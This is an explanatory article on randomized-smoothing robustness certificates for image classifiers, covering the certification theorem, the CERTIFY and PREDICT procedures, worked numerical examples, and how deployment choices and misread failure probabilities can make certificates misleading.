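# What a Probabilistic Robustness Certificate Guarantees and How It Can Mislead

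## What a smoothing certificate is and how it is computed

Randomized smoothing is a method for making an image classifier's answers provably stable against small changes to the image. A program makes many copies of the image, adds fresh random noise to each, runs an ordinary classifier on every copy, and returns the label that gets the most votes. A statistical procedure can also use such a vote to calculate a distance within which no change to the image alters the winning label. The certificate consists of the image, its label and that distance. It is probabilistic because the procedure uses a random sample of the possible noise, which can be unrepresentative.

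Smoothing addresses adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered, usually slightly, so that a classifier mislabels them. To a person, the altered photograph looks the same. According to the taxonomy of attacks from NIST, the US standards institute (2025), two research groups independently found an effective way to make such images for neural networks in 2013. Current products are still vulnerable. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) fooled GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 and Grok 4.2 using only long-known attack techniques.

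Whether a classifier withstands attack depends on what the attacker may do, so researchers specify a threat model, the set of changes they assume an attacker can make. For smoothing, the usual threat model is a ball in the L2 norm. The L2 norm of a change is its length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel value, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. A change of length 1.0 can move a single pixel value from 0 to 1, or a hundred pixel values by 0.1 each. The ball of radius r around an image x contains every image that differs from x by a change of length r or less. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) sets out a version in which the attacker knows the clean image and the network's architecture and parameters. The attacker may pick any point in the ball, but must do so before the defender draws the noise.

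A proof is useful because testing defences against known attacks has been unreliable. The typical defence paper proposed a new way to train a network or filter its inputs, and reported that it withstood the known attacks. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) notes that stronger attackers later broke many of the published defences. Among the work it cites is a 2017 paper by Carlini and Wagner that got past ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. NIST describes the same history. Testing shows only that the attacks tried so far have failed, so a proof is needed to cover every change in the ball, including those that no attacker has thought of yet.

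Proofs for ordinary neural networks existed, but they were hard to carry out on large ones. Cohen and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that exact methods had not scaled beyond networks of about 100,000 activations (the intermediate values a network computes). *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) still describes deterministic methods as scaling poorly to large models. Smoothing avoids this difficulty because its proof concerns the vote, so it only requires running the network many times.

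### The base classifier and the smoothed classifier

The base classifier, f, is the ordinary network. It takes one image and returns one label. The smoothed classifier, g, is defined from it:

g(x) = the label c for which P( f(x + ε) = c ) is largest, where ε ~ N(0, σ²I).

Here ε is Gaussian noise, an independent random number for each pixel value, and the noise level sigma (σ) is its standard deviation. So g(x) is the label that f gives most often when the noise is spread around x. The probability that f returns this winning label on a noisy copy is the top-class probability, p_A. Nobody can compute g exactly, since that would mean averaging a neural network over all possible noise, and every number on a certificate therefore comes from an estimate. (Whether a deployed system runs f or some version of g is a separate matter, and has to be checked.)

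The noise is far larger than the attacks it protects against. An image from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, usually enters a network as 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers. Gaussian noise at sigma 0.5 added to these numbers has a typical L2 length of about 194, while the certified distances in this field are mostly between 0 and 3. Cohen and his co-authors suggest thinking of the large random change as drowning out the small deliberate one.

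f therefore has to classify very noisy images. A network trained only on clean photographs has not learned to do this, so its votes scatter across classes. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) shows that training without noise sharply reduces the share of images that get a useful certificate, both on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. Developers either train f on noisy images at the same sigma or put a denoiser in front of an existing classifier, in which case f is the denoiser and classifier together. A badly prepared f gets small radii, or none, but the proof still holds for any radius it does get.

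p_A must be a share of all noisy copies, a condition that is easy to break without noticing. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) gives the example of a system that discards nine out of ten noisy inputs as unusable and finds that one label gets nine tenths of the remaining votes. The reported probability is 0.9, but the probability that a noisy copy both passes the filter and gets that label may be only 0.09. The proof applies to the 0.09, so putting 0.9 into the radius formula gives a positive radius that the proof does not support.

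### The theorem

The result that almost every smoothing certificate rests on is due to Cohen and colleagues. In its two-class form, where every label other than the winner counts as a single rival, it reads:

*Suppose f returns label A on noisy copies of x with probability at least p_A, and p_A is greater than 1/2. Then g(x + δ) = A for every change δ whose L2 norm is less than R = σ Φ⁻¹(p_A).*

R is the certified radius. Φ is the cumulative distribution function (CDF) of the standard normal distribution, so Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below z. The inverse, Φ⁻¹, converts a probability back to the corresponding z. Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, so a share of 50% gives a radius of zero. A share of 84% gives a radius of about one sigma, 97.7% gives about two, and 99.87% gives about three. The formula does not depend on how many layers f has, how its developers trained it, or whether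 it is deterministic.

The proof looks for the worst f that is consistent with what we know. Fix a change δ. There are now two clouds of noise, one centred on x and the other on x + δ. All we know about f is that the region of image space it labels A holds at least p_A of the first cloud. Imagine an opponent who may draw that region in any shape, subject to this one requirement, and who wants it to hold as little as possible of the second cloud. For each point z, what matters to the opponent is how dense the second cloud is there relative to the first. For two Gaussian clouds of the same width, this ratio depends only on how far z lies along the direction of δ, and it rises steadily in that direction. So the opponent fills in points starting from the far side, away from δ, where the ratio is lowest, and stops as soon as the region holds p_A of the first cloud. The result is everything on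 one side of a flat boundary at right angles to δ. That is why the worst-case f is a linear classifier. (Statisticians know the argument as the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which picks out the most powerful test between two hypotheses in the same way.)

The rest is bookkeeping. The flat boundary lies at a distance σ Φ⁻¹(p_A) from x. Moving the cloud by δ brings its centre closer to the boundary by the length of δ, and the share of the cloud that still falls on the A side is

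Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ ).

A's share of the vote under the worst possible f is above 1/2 exactly when ‖δ‖ is less than σ Φ⁻¹(p_A), that is, when the centre has not yet reached the boundary. The real f gives A at least this share, so A then keeps more than half of the vote under the real f too.

In *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019), Salman, Yang and colleagues derived the same radius another way, by bounding how fast g can change. Φ⁻¹ converts the vote share of label A at each image into a z-score, which can change by at most 1/σ per unit of L2 distance as the image moves. If the z-score starts at 2.29 and σ is 0.5, it can fall by at most 2 per unit, so the image must move at least 1.145 units before the z-score can reach zero, where A loses its majority.

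Cohen and colleagues also proved that R is the largest radius that can be certified from the vote shares at x alone. For any change longer than R, some base classifier with the same vote shares at x has a smoothed version that switches label. Most real networks are not that worst case, so a small R does not mean that an attack exists just beyond it. The certificate is sound but incomplete, meaning that a correctly issued certificate guarantees a stable label, but a label may also be stable without one. The 2019 paper gives an extreme example in which a one-dimensional f returns label B on an interval around x and label A everywhere else, with the interval just narrow enough for A to win at x. Moving away from x only lowers the share of noise that lands in the interval, so A wins everywhere, yet the radius the theorem certifies can be arbitrarily close to zero.

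In a 2019 test on ImageNet at sigma 0.25, the same authors took images that had been correctly labelled and certified, and attacked them beyond the certified radius R. They found a label-changing image within 1.5 R in 17% of cases and within 2 R in 53%. The attack can miss such images, so the true rates are at least this high.

Many papers print a longer formula, R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), where p_B is the probability of the runner-up label. Setting p_B to 1 − p_A gives the two-class form, which assumes that every vote not cast for A goes to one other label. This assumption is cautious and can make the radius smaller. With p_A at 0.6 and p_B at 0.1, the longer formula gives about 0.77σ and the two-class form about 0.25σ. Cohen and colleagues use the two-class form because, in their experiments, the votes that did not go to A tended to go to a single runner-up.

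### CERTIFY

The theorem requires p_A, whose exact value is unknown. The 2019 paper provides two procedures that work from samples, CERTIFY and PREDICT, and Sun and colleagues still used both in their 2025 experiments. CERTIFY, which issues the certificate, runs as follows with the 2019 paper's default settings.

1. Make 100 noisy copies of x and run f on each.
2. Take the label with the most votes as the candidate. Nothing else from these 100 votes is kept.
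3. Make 100,000 fresh noisy copies, run f on each, and count the votes for the candidate.
4. From that count, compute a lower bound on the candidate's true probability, using a method that overshoots the truth with probability at most alpha (α). The default for alpha is 0.001.
5. If the lower bound is above 1/2, return the candidate and the radius σ Φ⁻¹(lower bound). Otherwise abstain, that is, return no label and no radius.

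CERTIFY computes the lower bound from a second sample to avoid bias. The label that leads in the first sample is more likely than not to have been lucky there, so a bound computed from the same votes would tend to be too high. A wrong guess in step 2 does little harm. A label that is not the true winner has a probability of at most 1/2, so its lower bound will almost always fall below 1/2, which makes CERTIFY abstain.

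Step 4 uses the Clopper–Pearson bound (1934). If the candidate gets k votes out of n, the bound is the value of p at which the probability of getting k or more votes is exactly alpha. If the true probability were lower than the bound, the chance of getting k or more votes would be less than alpha, which is one in a thousand here.

The guarantee for CERTIFY is this: *with probability at least 1 − α over the noise it draws, CERTIFY either abstains or returns a label and a radius R such that g gives that label at every point closer to x than R.* The proof takes one line. If the lower bound really is below the true probability, and is also above 1/2, the theorem applies. A false certificate can come about only when the bound overshoots, and alpha caps how often that happens for a given input. (What alpha does and does not cover across many inputs needs care of its own.)

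### PREDICT

PREDICT returns a label without a radius, and it exists because certification is slow. On 2019 hardware, certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds, while PREDICT with 100 noisy copies took 0.15 seconds. Certification now takes less computation, but still more than a single network run. Zargarbashi and colleagues use about 2,000 runs per image as their standard for certification.

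The first line of PREDICT makes n noisy copies and counts the labels that f returns. The next lines pick out the two labels with the most votes and their counts, n_A and n_B. The last line computes the probability of a split at least this lopsided if each of those n_A + n_B votes were a fair coin toss. If that probability is alpha or less, PREDICT returns the leading label. Otherwise, it abstains. With 100 votes, all for the top two labels, and alpha at 0.001, PREDICT returns a label if the split is 67 to 33 but abstains if it is 66 to 34.

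PREDICT guarantees that the probability of returning a label other than g(x) is at most α, where g(x) is the label that would win the vote over all possible noise. If g is wrong about the photograph, PREDICT returns the wrong label even when it works perfectly. The guarantee also doesn't rule out abstention, which an attacker can sometimes force by moving the image to a point within the certified radius where the vote is nearly tied.

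### A worked example

In one example, the input is a photograph x, the base classifier is f, the noise level is 0.5 and alpha is 0.001. The most common label f gives to the first 100 noisy copies is "cat", so "cat" becomes the candidate. Of 100,000 fresh noisy copies, f labels 99,000 "cat".

The raw share is 0.99. The Clopper–Pearson lower bound is a little below it, at about 0.989, because with 100,000 votes there is little room for luck. Φ⁻¹ of the bound is about 2.290, and half of that is the certified radius:

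R = 0.5 × 2.290 ≈ 1.145.

Using 0.99 in the formula instead of the lower bound would have given 1.163, which is slightly larger but has no guarantee.

Now suppose that all 100,000 copies had come back "cat". The formula goes to infinity as p_A goes to 1, but from a unanimous sample we can conclude only, at the chosen alpha, that p_A is at least α^(1/n), which here is about 0.99993. Φ⁻¹ of that is 3.81, so at sigma 0.5 the largest radius CERTIFY can return with these settings is about 1.91. This limit applies even if f labels every image "cat", in which case g never changes its answer.

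The ceiling rises slowly with the number of copies, as the next table shows for alpha = 0.001.

| Noisy copies, all with the same label | Lower bound on p_A | Largest radius, in sigmas | Largest radius at sigma 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.99312 | 2.46 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 3.81 | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.999993 | 4.35 | 2.17 |

A radius of 4 sigma requires about 218,000 unanimous votes, and 5 sigma requires about 24 million. In practice, then, the only way to get much larger radii is to increase sigma, which makes the images harder for f to recognise. The 2019 ImageNet classifiers labelled 57% of images correctly at sigma 0.5 and 44% at sigma 1.0, without any minimum radius being required.

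The ceiling can also be used to check published figures. Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test images that are labelled correctly and certified to at least r. A summary table near the front of the 2019 paper lists 19% certified accuracy at radius 2.0 for a classifier with sigma 0.5. With 100,000 copies that cannot be right, because the ceiling for sigma 0.5 is 1.91. The detailed results in the appendix list zero for sigma 0.5 at that radius and 19% for sigma 1.0.

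At radii well under the ceiling, the result depends on the quality of f, and better classifiers have raised certified accuracy using the same 2019 theorem. Cohen and colleagues reached 49% certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 0.5. Salman and colleagues raised this to 56% in the same year by training f on adversarial examples made for g. Sun and colleagues include in their comparison a figure of 64.4% for a classifier that uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, as its denoiser, with 10,000 noisy copies and the same alpha.

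For the photograph in the example, the complete certificate is one sentence:

> The smoothed classifier g is built from the base classifier f with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.5. According to the certification procedure, g returns "cat" on x + δ for the image x and every change δ whose L2 norm is less than 1.145. The procedure issues a false certificate for x with probability at most 0.001 over its random draws of noise.

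The true label of x does not appear in it.

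## Establish which classifier the certificate covers

The certificate for the cat photograph covers g, but a supplier can run only the base network f or a program that estimates g from a vote over a finite number of noisy copies of the image. *Randomized Smoothing Under Attack* (Maho, Furon and Le Merrer, 2022) treats the program with n votes as a separate classifier, because it behaves like g only as n grows without limit. The program can also give different answers to the same image on different runs, while g always gives the same answer.

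### Where f and g disagree

Suppose the f from the cat example returned "dog" at every point within 0.1 of some point z, where z is at distance 0.5 from the photograph, and was otherwise unchanged. The bare network would then misclassify z, even though z is well inside the certified radius of 1.145. But Gaussian noise at sigma 0.5 moves a copy of an ImageNet-sized image a distance of about 194 in a random direction. The chance that a copy lands in the ball around z is less than 1 in 10^462,000 (an upper bound given by the ball's volume times the noise's maximum density). CERTIFY would therefore return the same label and radius as before, and g(z) would still be "cat".

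f could even return "dog" throughout the certified ball, including at the photograph itself, and the chance of a noisy copy landing in the ball would still be below 1 in 10^302,000. A certificate for g therefore doesn't constrain what f returns anywhere in that ball. If a supplier certifies the vote and then ships f alone to save computing time, the certificate doesn't cover the classifier customers use. That classifier may still resist some attacks. *Analyzing Accuracy Loss in Randomized Smoothing Defenses* (Gao, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2020) found in experiments that training on noisy images gives a network some robustness even without the vote, but this result is not a guarantee.

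g can also be wrong where f is right. In the earlier one-dimensional example, with label B on an interval and A everywhere else, A wins the vote at every point if the interval extends less than 0.674 sigma to each side of its middle (0.337 at sigma 0.5). If all of f's labels are correct, g is then wrong on the whole interval and can still have a valid certificate for the wrong label there. More generally, Gao and colleagues prove that for some tasks a classifier can reach zero error before smoothing, but no classifier can after it.

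Accuracy measured on f cannot be assumed to hold for g, and with image networks the gap can be very large. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* reports that when a CIFAR-10 network was trained only on clean images and then smoothed at sigma 0.5, CERTIFY returned the right label for 8.4% of test images, below the 10% expected from random guessing. With noise added during training, the figure was 63.4%.

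f and g do coincide when f is a two-class linear classifier, with a flat boundary between its labels. Gaussian noise is symmetric, so more than half of the copies always fall on the side where x lies, and the vote agrees with f. Cohen and colleagues show that the radius is then exact as well. If f returns the sign of w·x + b, the noise shifts that score by a normal random amount with standard deviation σ‖w‖, so

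p_A = Φ( |w·x + b| / (σ‖w‖) ), and σ Φ⁻¹(p_A) = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖.

Sigma cancels, leaving the ordinary distance from x to the boundary.

A slight curve in the boundary of f is enough to move the boundary of g away from it. Suppose f returns "cat" inside a sphere of radius 37,600 and "dog" outside it, and x lies 0.5 inside the surface. The space of valid images measures only 388 from corner to corner, so the surface looks flat at any scale that matters to an attacker. But the noise moves each copy of x 194 units, and over that distance the surface curves by 194² / (2 × 37,600), or about 0.5, which is the full distance from x to the surface. Half of the copies therefore land outside and the vote is tied, although x is still 0.5 from the boundary of f. If the surface curves the other way, x is farther from the boundary of g than from the boundary of f. Maho and colleagues make the same argument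 for boundaries of any shape and illustrate it with one photograph. They attacked an unsmoothed ResNet-50 (a standard image network) until its label changed, and in that direction the boundary of g lay about 4.0 beyond the boundary of f.

### What the deployed program inherits from g

Suppose the cat certificate is true, so that g returns "cat" everywhere in the ball. Each PREDICT call inside the ball draws fresh noise and may abstain, but the probability that it returns a class other than "cat" is at most PREDICT's alpha. This alpha applies to every call, whereas CERTIFY's alpha applies once, when the supplier draws up the certificate.

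PREDICT follows g closely on ordinary images. Cohen and colleagues tested this on ImageNet, taking g's label for each image to be the most common one among 100,000 noisy copies. With 100, 1,000 or 10,000 votes, PREDICT returned a different label from g on a share of images that rounded to zero. It still returned wrong labels for 23% to 30% of the images, because g's labels for them were wrong.

Many programs skip the test that makes PREDICT abstain and return the most common label. In a 2026 ImageNet experiment, Zargarbashi and colleagues take the label from a majority vote of 50 copies. The alpha guarantee does not cover a plain vote, which returns the wrong label much more often than PREDICT near the edge of the ball. At distance 1.12 from the cat photograph, the worst-case share for "cat" is Φ(2.290 − 1.12/0.5), or about 0.52. If the other 48% of votes go to "dog", a plain vote of 100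 returns "dog" about three times in ten. With the same 100 votes and alpha at 0.001, PREDICT returns "dog" about once in 10,000 calls and abstains on nearly all the rest.

More votes increase the distance within which a plain vote returns "cat" at least 99.9% of the time, even for the worst possible f. The last column of the next table gives this distance.

| Votes | Plain vote returns "dog" at distance 1.12 (worst case) | Distance within which a plain vote is right 99.9% of the time |
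|---|---|---|
| 100 | 31% | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 1.08 |
| 10,000 | 0.003% | 1.12 |

The last column is calculated from the smallest vote share at which a vote of that size fails no more than once in 1,000 tries. It gives the distance the image can move before the worst-case share falls to that level. For 100 votes the share is about 0.655, and Φ⁻¹(0.655) is 0.40, so the radius shrinks by 0.4 sigma, from 1.145 to about 0.94. Cohen and colleagues suggested in 2019 that one could certify a radius with a margin of this kind. For predictors that output numbers instead of labels, *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions* (Figueiredo, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2026) proves a guarantee directly for the finite-sample program. The guarantee is a lower bound on the probability that the program's output stays within a given region, for every input change up to a given length.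 A supplier of a plain-vote classifier could state the equivalent, and a buyer can calculate it from the number of votes, sigma and the lower bound on p_A.

By the same arithmetic, a wrong answer from a plain vote at distance 1.12 does not refute the certificate, since g may well return "cat" there. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* (2022) makes this objection to a reported attack that relied on majority votes alone. Refuting a certificate requires showing with high confidence that another label has the larger share at the altered image, for instance by running CERTIFY there.

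### Attacks on the finite vote

Maho and colleagues tested the program as an attacker would encounter it, using 200 random ImageNet photographs and a ResNet-50. They smoothed the network at sigma 0.05, which lowered accuracy by 3%, and at sigma 0.15, which lowered it by 12%. They also smoothed a version retrained on noise at sigma 0.25. Three black-box attacks, which use only the returned label, could each make up to 2,000 queries to find the smallest change that altered it. The changes they needed were at least 30 times as long as the certified radii. The program was more robust to all three attacks when it used fewer votes, although certifying a large radius requires many votes.

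Both results depend on the attacks used. All three attacks repeatedly halve an interval to find exactly where the label flips. A small random vote gives inconsistent answers near that point, which misleads the search, but the label-changing images still exist. The attack by Cohen and colleagues, which had full access to f, found such images within twice the certified radius in about half of cases. (The networks and noise levels differ, so the two figures are not strictly comparable.) Salman and colleagues, also attacking with full access, found that accuracy rises with the number of votes, because PREDICT abstains less often. A small vote can hinder an attacker who sees only labels, but that is no reason to prefer a small vote.

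An attacker can also exploit the randomness. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, considered an attacker who submits the same image repeatedly until one answer is wrong. They ran a noise-trained network on 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image, shuffled the votes into groups of n, and counted the winner of each group as one prediction, which gives 1,000 predictions per image when n is 100. They compared this with a version that resets the random seed before every prediction and so always adds the same noise. The random version's accuracy fell with each attempt at every vote size they tested, while the fixed version's stayed level.

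Their groups were plain votes without abstention, which makes the effect larger. In the cat example at distance 1.12, ten submissions to a plain vote of 100 have a 97% chance of producing at least one "dog" in the worst case. With PREDICT, the chance is only about 9% even after 1,000 submissions. Still, alpha is a limit per call, so a system that accepts unlimited retries has no fixed overall limit.

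Fixing the noise voids the certificate, because the theorem assumes noise that the attacker cannot anticipate. Once the copies are always the same, the program is an ordinary deterministic function, and an attacker who knows the seed can tailor a change to exactly those copies. A fixed seed can also make a wrong answer permanent on an image where the vote is close. Lucas and colleagues attacked both versions with full access to the network and found no practical difference in robustness from about five copies upward. They tested one standard attack in 2023, and a better attack could reveal one. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) proves that a majority vote over noise drawn once and then kept can stay close to the random classifier, provided the number of draws grows with the logarithm of the size of the attack set. This result bounds an average loss and does not restore a radius for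 any particular image.

Tests from 2026 have moved to other fields and tend to use few noisy copies. *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues, 2026) averaged 20 noisy runs of models that predict where a nearby vehicle will go. On recordings from German roundabouts, an attack that shifted the vehicle's past path by up to 0.25 metres raised one model's average error from 0.12 to 4.99 metres. Noise on the recorded positions reduced the error under attack to about 1.4 metres, but stronger noise on the vehicle's control inputs raised it to 10.6 metres. For a second model, noise on the positions nearly tripled the error even without an attack. The paper concludes that smoothing consistently helps, but this is true only for well-chosen settings.

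*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports that a detector with 200 votes withstood attacks up to 30 percentage points more often than its certified accuracy required. This is weak evidence because the attacks were made against a different model and then transferred to the detector, and because the comparison counts only inputs that the detector classified correctly before the attack, while certified accuracy counts all inputs.

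### Certificates calculated without the noisy vote

Slow certification pushes suppliers towards shortcuts. On a Raspberry Pi 4, a small hobbyist computer, certifying one CIFAR-10 image with 100,000 noisy copies took 690.9 seconds for a compact network. The method in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* took 1.4 seconds. It runs the network once, approximates it near x by a linear function, and draws votes from a simple distribution fitted to that approximation. It then uses the resulting lower bound in the usual radius formula.

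Those radii do not hold for g. At sigma 0.5, a radius of 0.5 requires at least 84% of noisy copies to get the winning label. For the CIFAR-10 network trained without noise, the shortcut certified 81.1% of test images at that radius. When CERTIFY ran the copies, only 0.8% of images met the standard with the right label. The approximation assumes small noise, but noise at this sigma has a typical length of about 28 on a CIFAR-10 image. The paper presents its radii as formal guarantees, but they describe the fitted distribution. A buyer should ask whether the votes behind a certificate came from running f on noisy images.

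### Questions for the supplier

**Does the production system add noise, and is it fresh for every request?** The certificate does not apply unless the answer to both is yes. A buyer can check this in part by submitting a borderline image many times. If the system votes over a small number of copies with fresh noise, its answer should sometimes change. Answers that never vary suggest that the system adds no noise or uses a fixed seed.

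**Which sigma does it use, and which version of f?** Each pair of f and sigma defines a different g, so a certificate computed at one sigma does not cover a system deployed at another. Certifying at a high sigma and deploying at a lower one can be tempting because the lower sigma may give better accuracy. Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifiers were 67% accurate at sigma 0.25 and 57% at 0.5. With 100,000 copies and alpha at 0.001, no certified radius at sigma 0.25 can exceed 0.95, so a radius of 1.145 cannot belong to such a system. Retraining or compressing the network also creates a new f, which needs new certificates.

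**How many votes does the classifier take, and does it ever abstain?** If it uses PREDICT, the reader needs to know its alpha. If it takes a plain vote, the reader needs to calculate the shorter radius for that number of votes. In both cases, the reader also needs to know whether the system limits repeated submissions.

**Does the preprocessing match what the supplier certified?** Any step between the noise and the network counts as part of f, and the theorem still holds as long as that step is the same in certification and production. One common preprocessing step, standardization, subtracts each colour channel's mean and divides by its standard deviation, about 0.225 for ImageNet. Cohen and colleagues added the noise before standardizing, so their radii are in original pixel units. If a supplier adds the noise after standardizing, a radius of 1.145 corresponds to about 0.26 in those units.

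Steps applied before the noise is added, such as resizing, change what the radius measures. If the system enlarges a small photograph by copying each pixel into a two-by-two block, every change an attacker makes to the original file doubles in length, so the certified radius for that file is half the stated one.

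## Read the failure probability correctly

The certificate for the cat photograph has a failure probability, alpha, of 0.001. Cohen and colleagues state the guarantee as a probability "over the randomness in CERTIFY", which is the noise it draws. If CERTIFY ran many times with fresh noise on the same photograph, with the same network and sigma, each run would have at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of returning a false certificate, meaning one with a radius inside which g changes its label somewhere. This limit applies to each image separately, including one that an attacker picked before CERTIFY drew its noise.

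### What alpha does not measure

A true certificate holds at every point of the ball, so alpha is not the share of the ball that is unsafe. A false certificate arises when an unrepresentative sample pushes the lower bound above the true p_A. With 100,000 copies, the resulting error in the radius is almost always small. Suppose the true p_A for the cat photograph were 0.98745, which supports a radius of 1.12. To return 1.145, CERTIFY would need at least 99,000 "cat" votes where 98,745 are expected, which has a chance of less than one in a trillion. So if sampling error has made the certificate false, the points that violate it most likely lie in a thin shell just inside the stated radius.

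Alpha is also not the chance that an attack succeeds. If the certificate is true, no change smaller than the radius alters the label g assigns, no matter how many the attacker tries. If it is false, at least one such change does alter the label, and an attacker who finds it can use it every time.

Cohen and colleagues proved that alpha limits how often CERTIFY returns a false certificate, counting all its runs on an image, including those that abstain. The most common mistake is to read alpha as the chance that a certificate already issued is false. The 2019 paper makes this mistake in an appendix about certificates that CERTIFY had issued on the test set, where it puts the probability that "each of these certifications is wrong" at less than alpha. Once CERTIFY has drawn its noise, the certificate is either true or false. Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in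 Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, points out that confidence intervals give no guarantee after the fact for any individual estimate.

The real failure rate is zero for images whose true p_A is above 0.99993. The lower bound cannot overshoot p_A for these images, because even a unanimous vote of 100,000 gives a bound of only 0.99993. Voráček uses this fact to show that the standard bound is more cautious than alpha requires.

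### How many of the issued certificates can be false

Alpha works like the false-positive rate of a medical test. When a disease is rare, even a very good test can produce many false alarms for each real case. In certification, the rare condition is robustness at a large radius.

Suppose a supplier runs CERTIFY on 10,000 images and keeps the certificates with a radius of at least r. Suppose also that g is stable out to r on only 100 of the images, and that all 100 get such a certificate. Each of the other 9,900 has up to a 0.001 chance of getting one too, so the supplier should expect up to about 10 false certificates. About 9% of the certificates it keeps would then be false, which is 90 times alpha.

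The next table repeats the calculation for other proportions of robust images, again with 10,000 runs and alpha at 0.001.

| Images robust at radius r | True certificates | Expected false certificates, at most | False share of those issued |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 9 | 0.9% |
| 1% | 100 | 10 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 10 | 50% |

These are worst cases, because an image has the full 0.001 failure probability only if its true p_A is just below what radius r requires, and few real images will be that close. As the cat example showed, an image whose p_A supports a radius of only 1.12 has practically no chance of being certified for 1.145.

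A buyer who does not know how many images are robust can still work out a rough limit on the fraction of certificates that are false by multiplying alpha by the number of runs and dividing by the number of certificates issued. The buyer needs to know the number of runs to do this. Suppose alpha is 0.001 and a supplier presents the 50 certificates with the largest radii from 10,000 runs. The expected number of false certificates among those 50 could be as high as 10. If those 50 were the only runs, it would be at most 0.05.

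### When all the certificates have to be true

Some claims require every certificate in a batch to be correct, such as the claim that g is stable on every image in a reference set. Over 1,000 independent runs at alpha 0.001, the chance of at least one false certificate can reach 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63%. Over 10,000 runs, it can exceed 99.99%.

The remedy is to divide the alpha intended for the whole batch by the number of runs. If each of 10,000 images gets an alpha of one in ten million, the chance of any false certificate in the batch is at most one in a thousand, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their chances.

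This change reduces the radius only slightly. With 100,000 copies, the largest radius CERTIFY can return falls from about 3.81 to 3.60 sigma, or from 1.91 to 1.80 at sigma 0.5. The radius for the cat photograph, with 99,000 of 100,000 votes, would fall from 1.145 to about 1.133. A supplier can make the change without running the network again, because the vote counts stay the same and only the bound needs recalculating. The supplier must recalculate it for all the images, including those whose certificates it would rather not show.

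### Approximate and exact certified accuracy

Published certified accuracies also contain some false certificates. The exact certified accuracy at radius r would count only the correctly labelled test images on which g really is stable out to r. Nobody can compute this for a large network, so papers go by the labels and radii that CERTIFY returned. Cohen and colleagues call the resulting figure the approximate certified accuracy, and they derive a correction that turns it into a lower limit on the exact figure. If A is the approximate accuracy on m test images, then with probability at least 1 − ρ

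exact accuracy ≥ [ A − α − √( 2α(1 − α) ln(1/ρ) / m ) − ln(1/ρ) / (3m) ] / (1 − α).

The first subtraction removes the false certificates expected if no image were truly robust. The other two allow for a batch with more false certificates than expected. The supplier chooses ρ, which limits the chance that the corrected figure is too high.

With alpha and ρ both at 0.001, an approximate accuracy of 49% on 500 images corresponds to a guaranteed accuracy of 48.0%. Cohen and colleagues plotted both versions for an ImageNet classifier at sigma 0.25 and found that the lines almost overlap. They reported only the approximate version, which was reasonable for the accuracies they were comparing.

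The correction matters more when certified accuracy is close to zero. In the example with 110 certificates from 10,000 images, assuming all the labels are right, it lowers certified accuracy by about a fifth, from 1.10% to 0.86%. On a test set of 500 images it subtracts about 1.1 percentage points, so an approximate accuracy of 1% guarantees nothing. The correction applies to one radius at a time, not to a whole curve. It accounts only for the noise in CERTIFY, not for how well the test images represent the images a customer will submit.

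The proof of the correction assumes that errors on different images are independent, which is true if CERTIFY draws new noise for each image. A program that resets its random seed before every image uses the same 100,000 noise patterns each time, and an unrepresentative set of patterns can then inflate many bounds at once. This does not change the expected number of false certificates, provided the supplier picked the seed without regard to the results, but it can make them cluster. With independent errors, a batch of 1,000 runs at the maximum failure probability of 0.001 typically contains zero, one or two false certificates. In the most extreme case of shared noise, 999 batches in 1,000 would contain none and the remaining one would contain 1,000. The formula above no longer applies when noise is shared, but dividing alpha by the number of runs still gives a valid joint guarantee, because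 that argument does not require independence.

### How a supplier can void the number

Alpha applies to a procedure fixed in advance and run once. Departing from that procedure can produce a certificate that looks the same but has a higher failure probability.

The simplest departure is to run CERTIFY again when the result is disappointing. For an image that falls just short of the target radius, each attempt has up to a 0.001 chance of producing a false certificate, so the chance of at least one in 100 attempts can reach 9.5%. Keeping the largest radius from ten runs raises the limit on the failure probability to about 1%. Trying several random seeds and publishing the best curve applies the same kind of selection to a whole test set. A supplier that wants several attempts can decide how many beforehand and divide alpha among them.

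Watching the votes come in and stopping when the bound looks favorable has a similar effect. The lower bound rises and falls as votes accumulate, so each check is another chance to find it above the true probability. If someone recalculated the ordinary bound after every vote indefinitely, it would eventually exceed the true probability with certainty, at least for any p_A strictly between 0 and 1. The same problem arises when 100,000 votes are slightly too few and the supplier adds more. Voráček notes that the first calculation has already used all of alpha, so no second test is allowed.

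Stopping early to abstain is harmless, because a program that abstains issues no certificate that could be false. If only 3 of the first 10 votes are for the candidate, the program can abstain and skip the other 99,990 runs. But every certificate it issues must be based on the full planned sample.

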